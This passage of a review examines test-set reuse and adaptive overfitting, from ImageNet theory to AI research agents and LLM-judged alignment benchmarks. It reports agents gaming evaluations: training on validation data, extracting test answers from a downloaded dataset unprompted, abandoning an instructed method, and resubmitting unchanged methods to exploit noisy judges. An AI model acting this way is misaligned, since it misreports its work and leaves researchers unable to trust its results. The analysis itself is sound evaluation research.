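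They also identify the conditions under which these guarantees fail. An analyst who sees only her last few questions and scores can overfit as badly as one who sees everything, because she can store old results in the design of her next model. Something similar could happen in real research, where a researcher may never have read the papers from five years earlier but still start from a recipe that contains choices made by test score in those papers. A progressive analyst with unlimited precision can also recover old scores, because they fade in her memory but never vanish.

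Zrnic and Hardt report no experiments. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* calls their idea interesting but apparently untestable as a claim about researchers, and objects that it gives no advice on avoiding or noticing overfitting.

### Methods with short descriptions

Researchers may score thousands of models and still end up with a method they can describe in half a page. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* uses the length of that description to bound the adaptivity gap. There are at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> descriptions of *b* bits, so the bound for models designed in advance can be extended to every model they describe, however many scores the researchers looked at.

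The bound is useful only if the model's description is short. ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model from 2015, has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, and a description that listed them all would be too long. But another researcher can train an equally good model from a written recipe, starting from different random numbers, so the paper measures the length of the recipe.

How much detail the recipe needs depends on what its reader already knows. The paper's imagined reader is an expert referee who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. He knows everything that was known about machine learning then and nothing discovered since. His knowledge can't depend on the test images, so it doesn't count toward the recipe's length. For example, "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough for him because momentum is an older technique. But researchers invented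 batch normalization later and may have adopted it because it raised ImageNet scores, so the recipe has to spell it out as a formula, which takes about 100 bits.

The researchers wrote such recipes for ResNet-152 and for DenseNet-264, a later model. They counted English text both at one bit per character and at ten bits per word from a small technical vocabulary. They also considered both a referee who knows AlexNet, the model that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and one who does not, since it is unclear whether he should. AlexNet may be independent of the 2012 images because its designers developed it on the 2010 contest data and described it in a paper due before the 2012 contest began.

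The bound on a model's population error $L_D$ is

$$L_D \le L_S + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\; p(1-p)\,\big(b + \log_2(C/\delta)\big)}{n}},$$

where $L_S$ is the measured error, *b* is the length of the recipe in bits and *p* is the value of the whole right-hand side, which one finds by solving the equation. *C* is the longest recipe allowed, here 5,000 bits, and *δ* is the 5% chance that the bound fails. The table gives the results for top-5 error, which is 100% minus top-5 accuracy.

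| Model | Measured error | Recipe length if the referee knows AlexNet | Bound on population error | Recipe length if he doesn't | Bound on population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 556 bits | 7.39 to 7.89% | 729 to 1,032 bits | 8.49 to 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 454 bits | 8.08 to 8.47% | 741 to 980 bits | 9.55 to 10.35% |

For ResNet-152, reuse can therefore have hidden at most 2.9 to 5.0 points of error, though the actual gap may be smaller. This bound is too loose to improve on the evidence from the replicates, since a few points of top-5 error amounted to a year or more of progress on ImageNet. However, it needs no fresh data, and the researchers point out that nobody can collect a second sample of a rare or one-time event, such as a year of stock prices.

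The counting rules are a weak point. The researchers take the figure of one bit per character from studies of ordinary English and leave an exact estimate for recipes to later work. They expect technical writing to be more predictable than ordinary prose, but a recipe in shorthand may well contain more information per character. If the true length were twice the largest estimate, the bound for ResNet-152 would rise from 9.5% to about 12.4%.

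A model with a short recipe can still be overfit. A referee who knew which of the 1,000 random lists to flip could rebuild the final list of the flip-and-vote attack. That information takes about 1,000 bits, roughly as many as the longest recipe for ResNet-152. On the attack's 10,000 yes-or-no examples, a recipe of that length allows a gap of up to 19 points between measured and true accuracy, and the attack gains ten. The bound for ResNet-152 is tighter mainly because ImageNet's test set is larger and the model's error is low.

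The argument fails when a method needs a long list of choices made by test score. It is also hard to apply to language models trained on web text, because the referee can't know anything written after the test set appeared, and no short recipe could supply that text. Using agents that start each run without memory, Bertran and colleagues were able to test the idea directly on tables, text and images. They found that short prompts were mostly enough to reproduce an agent's results.

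### Why rankings can outlast accuracy figures

The explanations so far concern the size of the adaptivity gap. Hardt, in an essay on his book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues instead that benchmarks can serve their main purpose even if their scores are wrong, because their main scientific product is the ranking of models, not the accuracy of each one.

His evidence is that rankings carry over to new data much better than accuracy figures do. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their order on ImageNet, and models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of noisy pictures from the web that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same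 order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets.

Rankings can survive because an adaptivity gap that is the same for every model cancels when models are compared. Harder images also preserve the order if they lower every model's score according to the same rule, as in the difficulty model by Recht and colleagues. Similar models also share most of the sampling noise in their scores, so the difference between their scores is less noisy than it would be if they erred independently.

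ImageNot is a stronger test of model designs than ImageNetV2 because researchers retrained the models on unrelated pictures. If the later designs had owed most of their lead to the particular images in ImageNet's validation set, they should have lost it on ImageNot, but the ranking was stable. A stable ranking helps someone choose a model, but it doesn't show how often that model will be wrong.

Hardt doesn't expect the same stability from language-model benchmarks, partly because outsiders can't tell how much of a model's training text resembled the test. A weaker model may rank higher because it was better prepared, so the gaps no longer cancel out. Hardt suggests briefly training all the models on the same task data before comparing them.

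The other reason is that these benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking, which raises the same problems as combining votes in an election. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on one task and B beats A on the other two, so B leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weaker models join. They score below both A and B on the two tasks that B wins, but between A and B on the task that A wins. B drops to fourth on that task and its average rank worsens to 2.0, so A now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the leaders in this way, and that the problem grows as the tasks become more varied.

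### Which explanations compete

Most of the explanations can be true at once. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* suggests that several of them work together, and its proof can be combined with the Ladder's. There are fewer possible histories when researchers react only to record scores, and also when they forget old scores. Short recipes reduce the number of possible final methods.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* is more skeptical of the alternatives. It objects to the idea of natural analysts and criticizes the similarity argument for assuming that models err independently on hard examples, which is difficult to check. This criticism applies to the estimate of 100 million models but not to the fourfold gain, which uses only the measured similarity. The paper also notes that the proof about many classes uses an unnatural distribution of examples, so its relevance to ImageNet is unclear.

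Few of these explanations conflict. Progressive and conservative analysts behave in opposite ways, so the same researcher can't be strongly both, but the other explanations differ mainly in how much of the effect each accounts for. They also make different predictions. If the number of classes matters most, yes-or-no benchmarks should show larger gaps, but the Kaggle contests give no indication of this. If similarity between models matters most, the gaps should grow when researchers try many unrelated kinds of model. If short recipes matter most, the gaps should depend more on the complexity of the final method than on the number of scores.

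Overfitting was usually small in the Kaggle contests, which covered many kinds of data and models, but the contests do not show why. Researchers have tested model similarity and the number of classes mainly on image classifiers and in simulations. Only the explanations based on record-only feedback and short recipes have been tested directly on text and tables, in the experiments with research agents.

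| Condition | Why it limits overfitting | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers react only to new records | Few possible histories of feedback | Learning from failed attempts, or many criteria that each have their own records |
| Models make the same mistakes | Models share their luck, so choosing or combining them gains little | Unrelated kinds of model, or models chosen because they err differently |
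| Each example has many plausible answers | A score reveals little about the right answers | Yes-or-no labels, or a good model that narrows each example to two candidates |
| Analysts discount old or new results | Only a limited number of scores can affect the next model | Recipes that pass on old choices, or exact records of every score |
| Successful methods have short descriptions | Few methods are possible in the end | Long lists of choices made by test score, or training data that can't be described briefly |
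| Users need only the ranking | Errors that all models share cancel | Near-ties, unequal exposure to the test data, or rankings that combine many tasks |

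## Research agents that search against a validation set

A research agent edits a training script, trains a model, gets a score on a validation set and decides what to change next. Bertran and colleagues instructed their agents to repeat this without stopping, keeping any change that improved the score and undoing any that didn't. The agents ran up to several hundred trials on a task, whereas a human project typically tries about 30 configurations. Because the agents can run many more trials and keep changes based only on the score, one might expect more overfitting than in human research.

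Shin (2026) points out in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* that researchers usually search a list of options they fixed in advance, such as which variables to include. An agent can change more, because it can also rewrite the code that produces the predictions.

Unlike a researcher, who can't forget the scores she has seen, a new agent starts with no memory of an earlier agent's search. Bertran and colleagues used this difference to test the idea that successful methods overfit little because they have short descriptions.

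### Passing on a 32-token recipe

Every agent in the study was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus. For each of eight tasks, the researchers prepared training data and equally sized validation and holdout sets. They kept the validation examples out of the agent's workspace, so the agent could only submit a model and receive a validation score. They scored the holdout themselves after the search. The instructions were neutral: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide."

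The experiment had four steps:

1. One agent, the explorer, searches for a good model. Each new best validation score marks a checkpoint.
2. Another agent reads the explorer's complete log and compresses the strategy at each checkpoint into a recipe of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Other agents check the recipe for missing details.
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, receives the recipe and the training data but no validation data. It trains a model without any further tuning.
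4. The researchers score the reproducer's model on the validation set and compare it with the explorer's.

The explorer can pass on what it learned about particular validation examples only through the recipe, so if its lead came from fitting those examples, the reproducer should lose that lead.

| Task | What the model does | Validation examples | Checkpoints | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
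| Folktables | Predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000 | 50,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Gene expression | Classifies artificial gene measurements | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| SST-2 | Judges whether a text is positive or negative | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward model | Predicts which of two chatbot answers people preferred | 5,000 | 4 | 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predicts the next piece of text | 5 million tokens | 5 | 5 |
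| CIFAR-100 diffusion | Removes noise from images, as image generators do | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
| ImageNet | Classifies photographs | 25,000 | 7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifies small images | 5,000 | 8 | 7 |

The reproducers matched 38 of the 41 checkpoints, and the counts were the same for both recipe lengths. In the three failures, the short recipe left out important details. Validation and holdout scores also stayed close throughout the searches. On WikiText-103, the researchers shortened the recipe further and gave each version to five reproducers. The explorer's strategy included about 30 non-standard choices, yet a 16-token recipe was enough to reproduce its performance. Performance fell sharply at eight tokens because the recipe no longer included the batch size and two features of the network.

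The criterion for a match was lenient, however. A reproducer passed if its score was at most 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms, which is 4.7 points for an accuracy of 94%. Bertran and colleagues also tried reproducers with no recipe on six of the tasks, and these did about as well as the explorer's first model. On SST-2 they averaged 91.1%, while the best model in a later experiment reached 94.3%, so an empty recipe would probably have passed. The gene expression task is better evidence, because an empty recipe averaged 61.8% there and the best model reached 74.9%, so most of the improvement had to come through the recipe.

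The formal guarantee is weak at these recipe lengths. For recipes of at most *B* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a validation set of *n* examples, the 95% margin of error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln V+\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

For 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula gives about six points with 50,000 validation examples and 20 points with 5,000. Bertran and colleagues note that it counts every possible string of tokens, most of which no agent would write. It also covers only the reproducer's model. A close match suggests that the explorer's own model isn't overfit, but doesn't prove it.

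The reward model is the task closest to measuring alignment, because developers use reward models to train chatbots to be helpful and harmless. It is scored by log loss, where lower is better and a model that always answers 50–50 gets 0.693. The explorer's first model scored 0.672 on the holdout, barely better, so there was plenty of room for improvement. All four of the explorer's checkpoints were reproducible, but four checkpoints from one search are a small sample.

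### One bit of feedback per trial

Bertran and colleagues then told the explorer only whether each model had beaten the previous best, not its score. This is stricter than Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which also displays the new record. On every task's holdout, explorers limited in this way matched or slightly beat those that saw full scores. The researchers suggest that the useful changes were large enough for a yes or no to reveal them.

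One-bit feedback also makes it possible to calculate a confidence interval for the explorer's own model. The researchers decided in advance to stop after 50 trials or seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so by the *j*-th improvement there are at most

$$N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$$

possible sequences of answers, and each leads the explorer to one particular model. For the seventh improvement, that is about 14 million models, few enough for the ordinary bound. If the 5% chance of error is shared equally among the seven possible improvements, the margin at the *j*-th is

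$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(280\,N_j)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 validation examples, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. For classification tasks, the researchers used a tighter formula, which relies on scores near 100% varying less than scores near 50%. The table gives the margins for the final models.

| Task | Validation examples | Final accuracy | Simple margin, in points | Tighter margin, in points |
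|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| SST-2 | 20,000 | 94.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 4.7 | 2.5 |

In some searches, the intervals for early and late models did not overlap, which shows that the agent made real progress. Validation and holdout scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. Chance alone typically produces a difference of 0.2 to 0.5 points between two sets of these sizes, and picking the best of 50 models could add as much as about 0.8 points. The 1.9-point gap is therefore probably a real but small effect of the search.

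Both experiments assume that the agent knew nothing about the validation data beforehand. All the real datasets are public, so a language model may have seen them in training. Bertran and colleagues argue against this possibility because the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, but they agree that only data collected after the language model was trained would settle the question.

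### Agents that could see the validation examples

The researchers also tried to make the agents overfit. They put the validation examples and their labels in each agent's workspace and told it that its only goal was to maximize the validation score. On five tasks they also shrank the validation set, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10, and on two of these they added wrong labels.

The agents soon found that the best way to raise the score was to train on the validation examples. Some fine-tuned their models on these examples, and others mixed them into the training data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score in relative terms. The reward-model agent also trained on validation examples, although its validation set was as large as before.

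To detect this overfitting, the researchers gave reproducers short recipes of 128 tokens and flagged a checkpoint whenever the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. The method requires a fresh agent and the original training set, but no fresh data.

These were easy cases, though. A model with 94% accuracy on the validation set and 88% on the holdout would count as honest, since the relative difference is under 10%. Much of the overfitting was also contamination, because the agents trained on the examples used to score them. The result is weak evidence on whether the method can detect an adaptivity gap of two or three points that an agent builds up from scores alone.

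### Agents on old Kaggle competitions

Agents that check their own work have had larger gaps. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions. An agent has 24 hours per task and earns a medal if its submission would have ranked high enough among the human contestants. The agents wrote their own evaluation code, usually with five-fold cross-validation, and submitted the solution with the best validation score.

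One widely used agent, AIDE, kept improving its validation score for the whole 24 hours, but its medal rate on the test data leveled off and then fell slightly. To measure how much the unreliable validation scores hurt performance, the researchers let the agents use the test scores instead, both to guide the search and to choose the final solution.

| Agent | How it searches | Increase in medal rate with test scores, in points |
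|---|---|---|
| AIRA, tree search | Sometimes returns to less promising solutions | 9.4 |
| AIRA, evolutionary | Keeps a group of solutions and combines them | 12.4 |
| AIRA, greedy | Always works on the best solution so far | 15.0 |
| AIDE, greedy | Same, with different instructions for writing code | 16.6 |

Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong final solution. When the agents searched by validation score but the final solution was chosen by test score, medal rates rose by 9 to 11.6 points. This closed the whole gap for the tree search and evolutionary agents and over 60% of it for the others. Counting the best of the top three solutions by validation score raised medal rates by about ten points.

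These figures show that the agents had often already found a better solution than the one they submitted. They are not adaptivity gaps, because they don't measure how far the agents' validation scores overstated the quality of the submitted solutions. Some of the extra medals are luck, because picking the solution with the best test score, or the best of three submissions, overfits to the test set. Medals also exaggerate small differences, because a tiny change in score can move a solution across the threshold.

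### Evaluation that the agent doesn't control

Several of the same researchers later built a new agent, and in *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) argue that most of what earlier work had called overfitting was noise in the evaluation. When each solution is scored on its own random split of the data, one that gets an easy split can beat a better one. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, and on 5% of examples one is right and the other is wrong. Chance typically moves the difference between their scores by 0.7 percentage points if both are scored on the same 1,000 examples, and by 1.3 points if each is scored on a different 1,000.

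The agents' own evaluation code also contained mistakes. In one competition, the task was to predict which of two chatbots a person had preferred, or whether they had tied. An agent stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function up for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function then returned a log loss of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that selects solutions by this score will keep that one as its best for the rest of the run.

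Hambardzumyan and colleagues changed the procedure in three ways. They split the labeled data once, before the search, into 80% for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for choosing the final solution. They hid the labels of the two 10% parts from the agents, and they used a separate program to calculate every score. They tested the new agent on 30 MLE-bench competitions for up to 72 hours, with and without this protocol. The table gives the average percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entries the agent would have beaten.

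| Hours of search | With hidden, fixed evaluation | With the agents' own evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

Each average has a standard error of about four points, and the paper's text gives slightly smaller differences of 13.0 and 18.4 points for 24 and 72 hours. Without the protocol, performance stopped improving after 24 hours, but most of the difference was already there after three hours. If the agents had slowly overfitted to the validation data, the difference should have started small and grown. Unreliable scores would hurt performance from the start, although three hours on eight processors is a fairly long search.

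A further comparison supports the researchers' explanation. Choosing the final solution by the scores that guided the search gave nearly the same results as choosing it by the unused 10%, and performance on the test data kept improving with either method. If the agents had overfitted to the search data, the first method should have been clearly worse. Choosing by test score would have gained only about four more percentile points.

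The experiment doesn't show which part of the protocol helped most, because the researchers switched all of it on or off at once. Fixed splits, hidden labels and outside scoring each remove a different problem. The distinction between noise and overfitting also matters less than it seems to, since choosing a solution for its lucky score is also overfitting, though the two have different remedies. A fixed split reduces the noise between solutions, but a long enough search can overfit to it.

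Hiding the labels doesn't help if the answers are on the internet. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their agent on 20 research tasks from another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, where it beat the best published result on 11. They read the code and found that only six of the 11 were clean. In a task about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and extracted the test answers, for a perfect score of 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. In a language task, it had trained on examples from the test set. Nobody had told the agent to cheat. Comparing validation and test scores would not have revealed the cheating in the financial task, because the agent had the answers to both sets.

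### Locked evaluators and later data

Shin's study at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia applied a similar safeguard to economics. The task was to combine the forecasts of 23 professional forecasters into a better forecast of euro area growth, though a simple average is hard to beat. The agent could edit only the file containing the forecasting method. A locked program scored each version on 65 forecast dates up to 2016, and a log recorded every attempt, including failures.

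Shin ran the search three times, for 661 experiments in all. He collected the data for 2017 to 2025 only afterwards, and scored each final method on them once. The table gives forecast errors relative to those of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Experiments | Up to 2016 (search data) | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier rule with at most six forecasters | – | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
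| Agent, run 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Agent, run 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agent, run 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

All three runs looked good on the search data. On the later data, run 2 kept less than half of its improvement, and run 3 was worse than the simple average. Run 3 had looked better than run 1 during the search, so choosing between them by search score would have picked the wrong one. The later period has only 36 quarters and includes the pandemic, so even run 2's advantage could be luck (p = 0.13). A change in the economy could also explain part of the drop. Shin also warns that the language model may have learned about these years in training, so the later data may not be completely fresh.

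Shin had told the agents to improve the tuning of one method and not to combine it with others, but he had also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. The log, unlike the scores, shows that Run 2 gradually abandoned that method and built a different one based on ranking the forecasters. The locked program enforced only the rules that Shin had written as code, not those he had written in English.

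A much smaller validation set produced clearer overfitting. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent had to choose 32 of 107 computer tasks so that an AI model's score on those 32 would predict its score on all of them. The agent had results from six models. The researchers tested each method the agent tried by fitting it to five models and predicting the sixth, and reported only the average error to the agent. Over 34 methods, that error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model that the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00. One extra model is a limited test, but the final gap between the two errors is hard to attribute to chance.

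### Why the results differ

The amount of validation data explains much of the difference. The next table shows how many points too high the best validation score is on average, if all the models are 80% accurate and make independent mistakes.

| Validation examples | Best of 10 models | Best of 100 models | Best of 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
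| 50,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 trials raises the overstatement by only about half, while making the validation set 25 times larger reduces it by four fifths. Agents that simply keep the best model can therefore run many more trials than people without much harm, as long as the validation set is large. The validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' neutral experiments had at least 5,000 examples. Shin's validation set had 65 dates, and the task-selection agent's had six models.

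A smaller validation set can work better when the number of evaluations is limited. *RoboPhD* (2026) compared validation sets of 200 and 100 examples for two programs that improve AI systems by repeatedly editing them, with a fixed limit of 1,500 evaluations. For one of the programs, the smaller set allowed about 13 candidates instead of seven. The smaller set gave better test scores in all eight comparisons. With so few candidates, the gain from trying more of them outweighed the extra noise.

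Access to the validation examples matters more than the number of trials, because an agent that can see them may train on them. The stress test by Bertran and colleagues changed both access and instructions at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. An agent that had the same aggressive instructions but couldn't see the examples might still have exploited the scores, or it might have behaved like the neutral agents. The AIRS-Bench audit suggests that an agent can take shortcuts without aggressive instructions when it has access to the answers.

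Who or what calculates the score also matters. Bertran and colleagues and Shin calculated scores outside the agent's control, while the agents in the study by Toledo and colleagues wrote their own evaluation code. *Compiled Agency* (2026), a study of coding agents that write game-playing programs and check their own work, reports that the agents' validation results followed the pattern theory predicts for reused holdouts.

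The searches so far may also have been too short to show the worst overfitting that repeated scoring can cause. On 20,000 yes-or-no examples, even the flip-and-vote attacker would gain only about 1.6 points with 50 scores, but about 21 points with 10,000. Agents that keep only the best model overfit far less than this, but an agent that combined information from all its failed trials could come closer. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found no such overfitting in 72 hours but caution that it may appear as agents get more computing power.

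## What a fresh test set can and cannot check in an alignment metric

Most of the scores that research agents have optimized so far were close to the goal. For example, an image classifier that labels more fresh photographs correctly is a better classifier. Alignment metrics are less certain measures of the goal, because a model can score better on any number of fresh prompts without becoming more honest or less harmful.

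### Typical alignment metrics

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assembled benchmarks for ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Research agents then tried to train these failures out of small language models. The benchmarks average about 200 test examples each, and the researchers accepted as few as 25.

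Some of the benchmarks' graders apply a rule, such as checking whether an answer matches an expected one. Others use a language model as a judge, because simple rules can't determine whether a free-form answer helps someone do harm. For longer exchanges, the grader uses the whole transcript.

The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool without fixed prompts. One language model invents a scenario and talks to the tested model for up to five turns, then a judge scores the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. Every audit produces new conversations but uses the same judge.

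### Splitting the error of a score

Suppose a grader passes or fails each of a model's answers. Let $A_S$ be the share it passes on the reused test set, $A_D$ the share it would pass on unlimited prompts from the same source, and $T$ the share of answers that really are acceptable. The error of the score then has two parts:

$$A_S - T = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - T)}_{\text{proxy gap}}$$

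A fresh test set with the same grader gives a new estimate of $A_D$. Its difference from $A_S$ reflects the adaptivity gap, sampling error and any distribution gap. The comparison doesn't use the true share *T*, so the result would look the same whether the proxy gap were zero or 50 points.

ImageNet has a proxy gap too, since people disagree about what some of its photographs show. But its labels are fixed, so any mistakes in them are the same for every model. A judge grades the model's own words, so the judge's mistakes can depend on how the model writes.

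### A lucky variant

Suppose an agent tries 100 variants of a model. Each gives a harmful answer to 10% of prompts, and the grader makes no mistakes. On a test set of 200 prompts, a variant fails 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of about four. If the variants fail independently, the one with the fewest failures fails only about ten times, an apparent failure rate of 5%. This is the winner's curse that Zhang and colleagues simulated with equally good prompts.

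On 200 fresh prompts, the same variant again fails about 20 times, so its measured failure rate returns to about 10%. A single fresh set of this size is a rough check, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 3,500 prompts.

Chen and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, which can make a lucky gain look large. If the original model passes 90% of the prompts, a rise to 95% closes half of the gap to a perfect score. If it passes 50%, the best of 100 equally good variants would close about 18% of the gap by luck.

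### A variant that the grader misjudges

Now suppose that one of the 100 variants still gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, but words them so that the grader misses four out of five. The grader never flags an acceptable answer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation between the true failure rate *θ* and the rate *p* that a grader records:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

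Here $q_1$ is the share of failures that the grader catches and $q_0$ the share of acceptable answers that it passes. With $q_1$ = 0.2, $q_0$ = 1 and *θ* = 0.1, the recorded failure rate is 2%, or about four failures in 200 prompts, whether the prompts are old or new. The search also selects the misjudged variant almost every time, since the lowest count among the other variants is about ten recorded failures.

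| | Lucky variant | Misjudged variant |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failure rate, reused test set | 5% | 2% |
| Recorded failure rate, fresh test set | 10% | 2% |
| True failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Adaptivity gap, in points | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy gap, in points | 0 | 8 |

A larger test set reduces only the error due to chance. With 20,000 prompts, the luckiest of the correctly graded variants would have a recorded rate of about 9.5%, close to its true rate. The misjudged variant would still have a recorded rate of 2%, and the search would choose it with near certainty. More data makes the estimates of the recorded rates more precise, which makes the search more likely to select a variant that the grader scores too favorably.

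Both gaps can occur together. If the grader missed four in five failures of every variant, each variant's recorded failure rate on unlimited prompts would be 2%. The chance that at least one variant had no recorded failures on the 200 test prompts would then be 83%. A fresh set would raise that variant's recorded rate from 0% to about 2%. The researchers would notice the overfitting and correct for it, but their estimate would still be eight points below the true rate of 10%.

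### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Researchers who know how often the grader errs can solve the equation for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a long-standing correction in epidemiology:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

For the misjudged variant, this gives 0.02/0.2, the correct 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded.

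The calibration set has to include answers from the variant in question. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that sharing one calibration set can bias a comparison if the grader's error rates differ between models. If researchers calibrated the grader on the original model and found that it caught 90% of failures, they would correct the misjudged variant's failure rate from 2% to 2.2%.

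At least one deployed system has caught as few problems as the grader in this example. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automated checks on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders with a full human review of its conversations. In one batch, the checks caught two of nine recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the checks flagged none. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true rate when the checks record no failures.

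Much of this was a design fault. The judge often noted problems with order confirmation or the shopping cart, but its scoring form had no category for them. It filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice", and the program that decided whether a conversation had passed ignored brand voice scores. The sample is small (the 95% interval for two out of nine runs from 6% to 55%), and taking coffee orders is very different from a test of alignment. But the checks did worst on problems that show up only across several turns, which could matter for alignment metrics that use long conversations.

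### Do the conditions for small overfitting hold?

Overfitting stayed small on image benchmarks and in most large Kaggle contests, but alignment metrics only partly share the conditions of those tests. The clearest difference is test size. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, about 50 times the number of prompts in a typical alignment benchmark. The next table shows the apparent failure rate of the luckiest of 100 equally good variants, assuming the variants fail independently and the grader makes no mistakes.

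| Test prompts | True failure rate 10% | True failure rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.3% | 1.7% |

Rare failures make small test sets even less informative. With a true failure rate of 2%, the luckiest variant usually shows no failures. Even without search, a model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 200 prompts without a failure. A clean result on 200 prompts rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the original model scored well below perfect, and they list rare failures as an open problem.

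*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when failures are rare, the grader's false alarms also become the main source of error. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. If a model's true failure rate is 0.5%, the grader records a rate of about 2.4%, and about four fifths of the recorded failures are false alarms. A search could remove these by avoiding whatever triggers them, without preventing any real failures.

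Alignment metrics often have several criteria. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues optimized three to five benchmarks per failure and had to preserve the model's score on three tests of general ability. Combining benchmarks into one number reduces the effect of luck, because a variant has to be lucky on all of them. With four benchmarks of 200 prompts each, the luckiest of 100 variants would have an average recorded rate of about 7.4%, compared with 5.1% on one benchmark. But the agents also saw their result on each benchmark, and Allouah and Duchi proved that separate results can allow much more overfitting.

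The agents therefore received much more than a single score, and a shared leaderboard and forum also showed them other agents' scores and code. Limiting the feedback to one bit per trial, as Bertran and colleagues did, would not make a test set of 200 prompts reliable, because their guarantee would still have a margin of 12 points for the first model and about 23 for the seventh improvement.

Scoring an alignment metric can also involve chance. An image classifier normally gives a photograph the same label every time, but a language model may word its answer differently on each run, and the judge's grade may vary too. Agents can exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those 39 were resubmissions of this kind.

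Similarity between candidates is the condition that holds best. Of the methods the agents proposed against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those against power seeking used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. If the 100 variants in the lucky case agreed on 95% of the prompts, the luckiest would appear to fail about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if they failed independently. However, similarity does not protect against the proxy gap, because a grader that misjudges the answers from one popular method will probably misjudge those from similar methods too.

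The agents also had no access to the test items. Choosing methods by their scores is enough to cause adaptive overfitting, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an agent without this access "cannot overfit a benchmark". They acknowledge elsewhere that the score of the best of roughly 150 methods is too high. Hiding the items does prevent agents from training on them, which the agents in Bertran and colleagues' stress test did when they could. But the benchmarks are public, and the agents knew their names and could search the web. In ten of the 39 cheating cases, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format.

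### Training on the metric and recognizing a test

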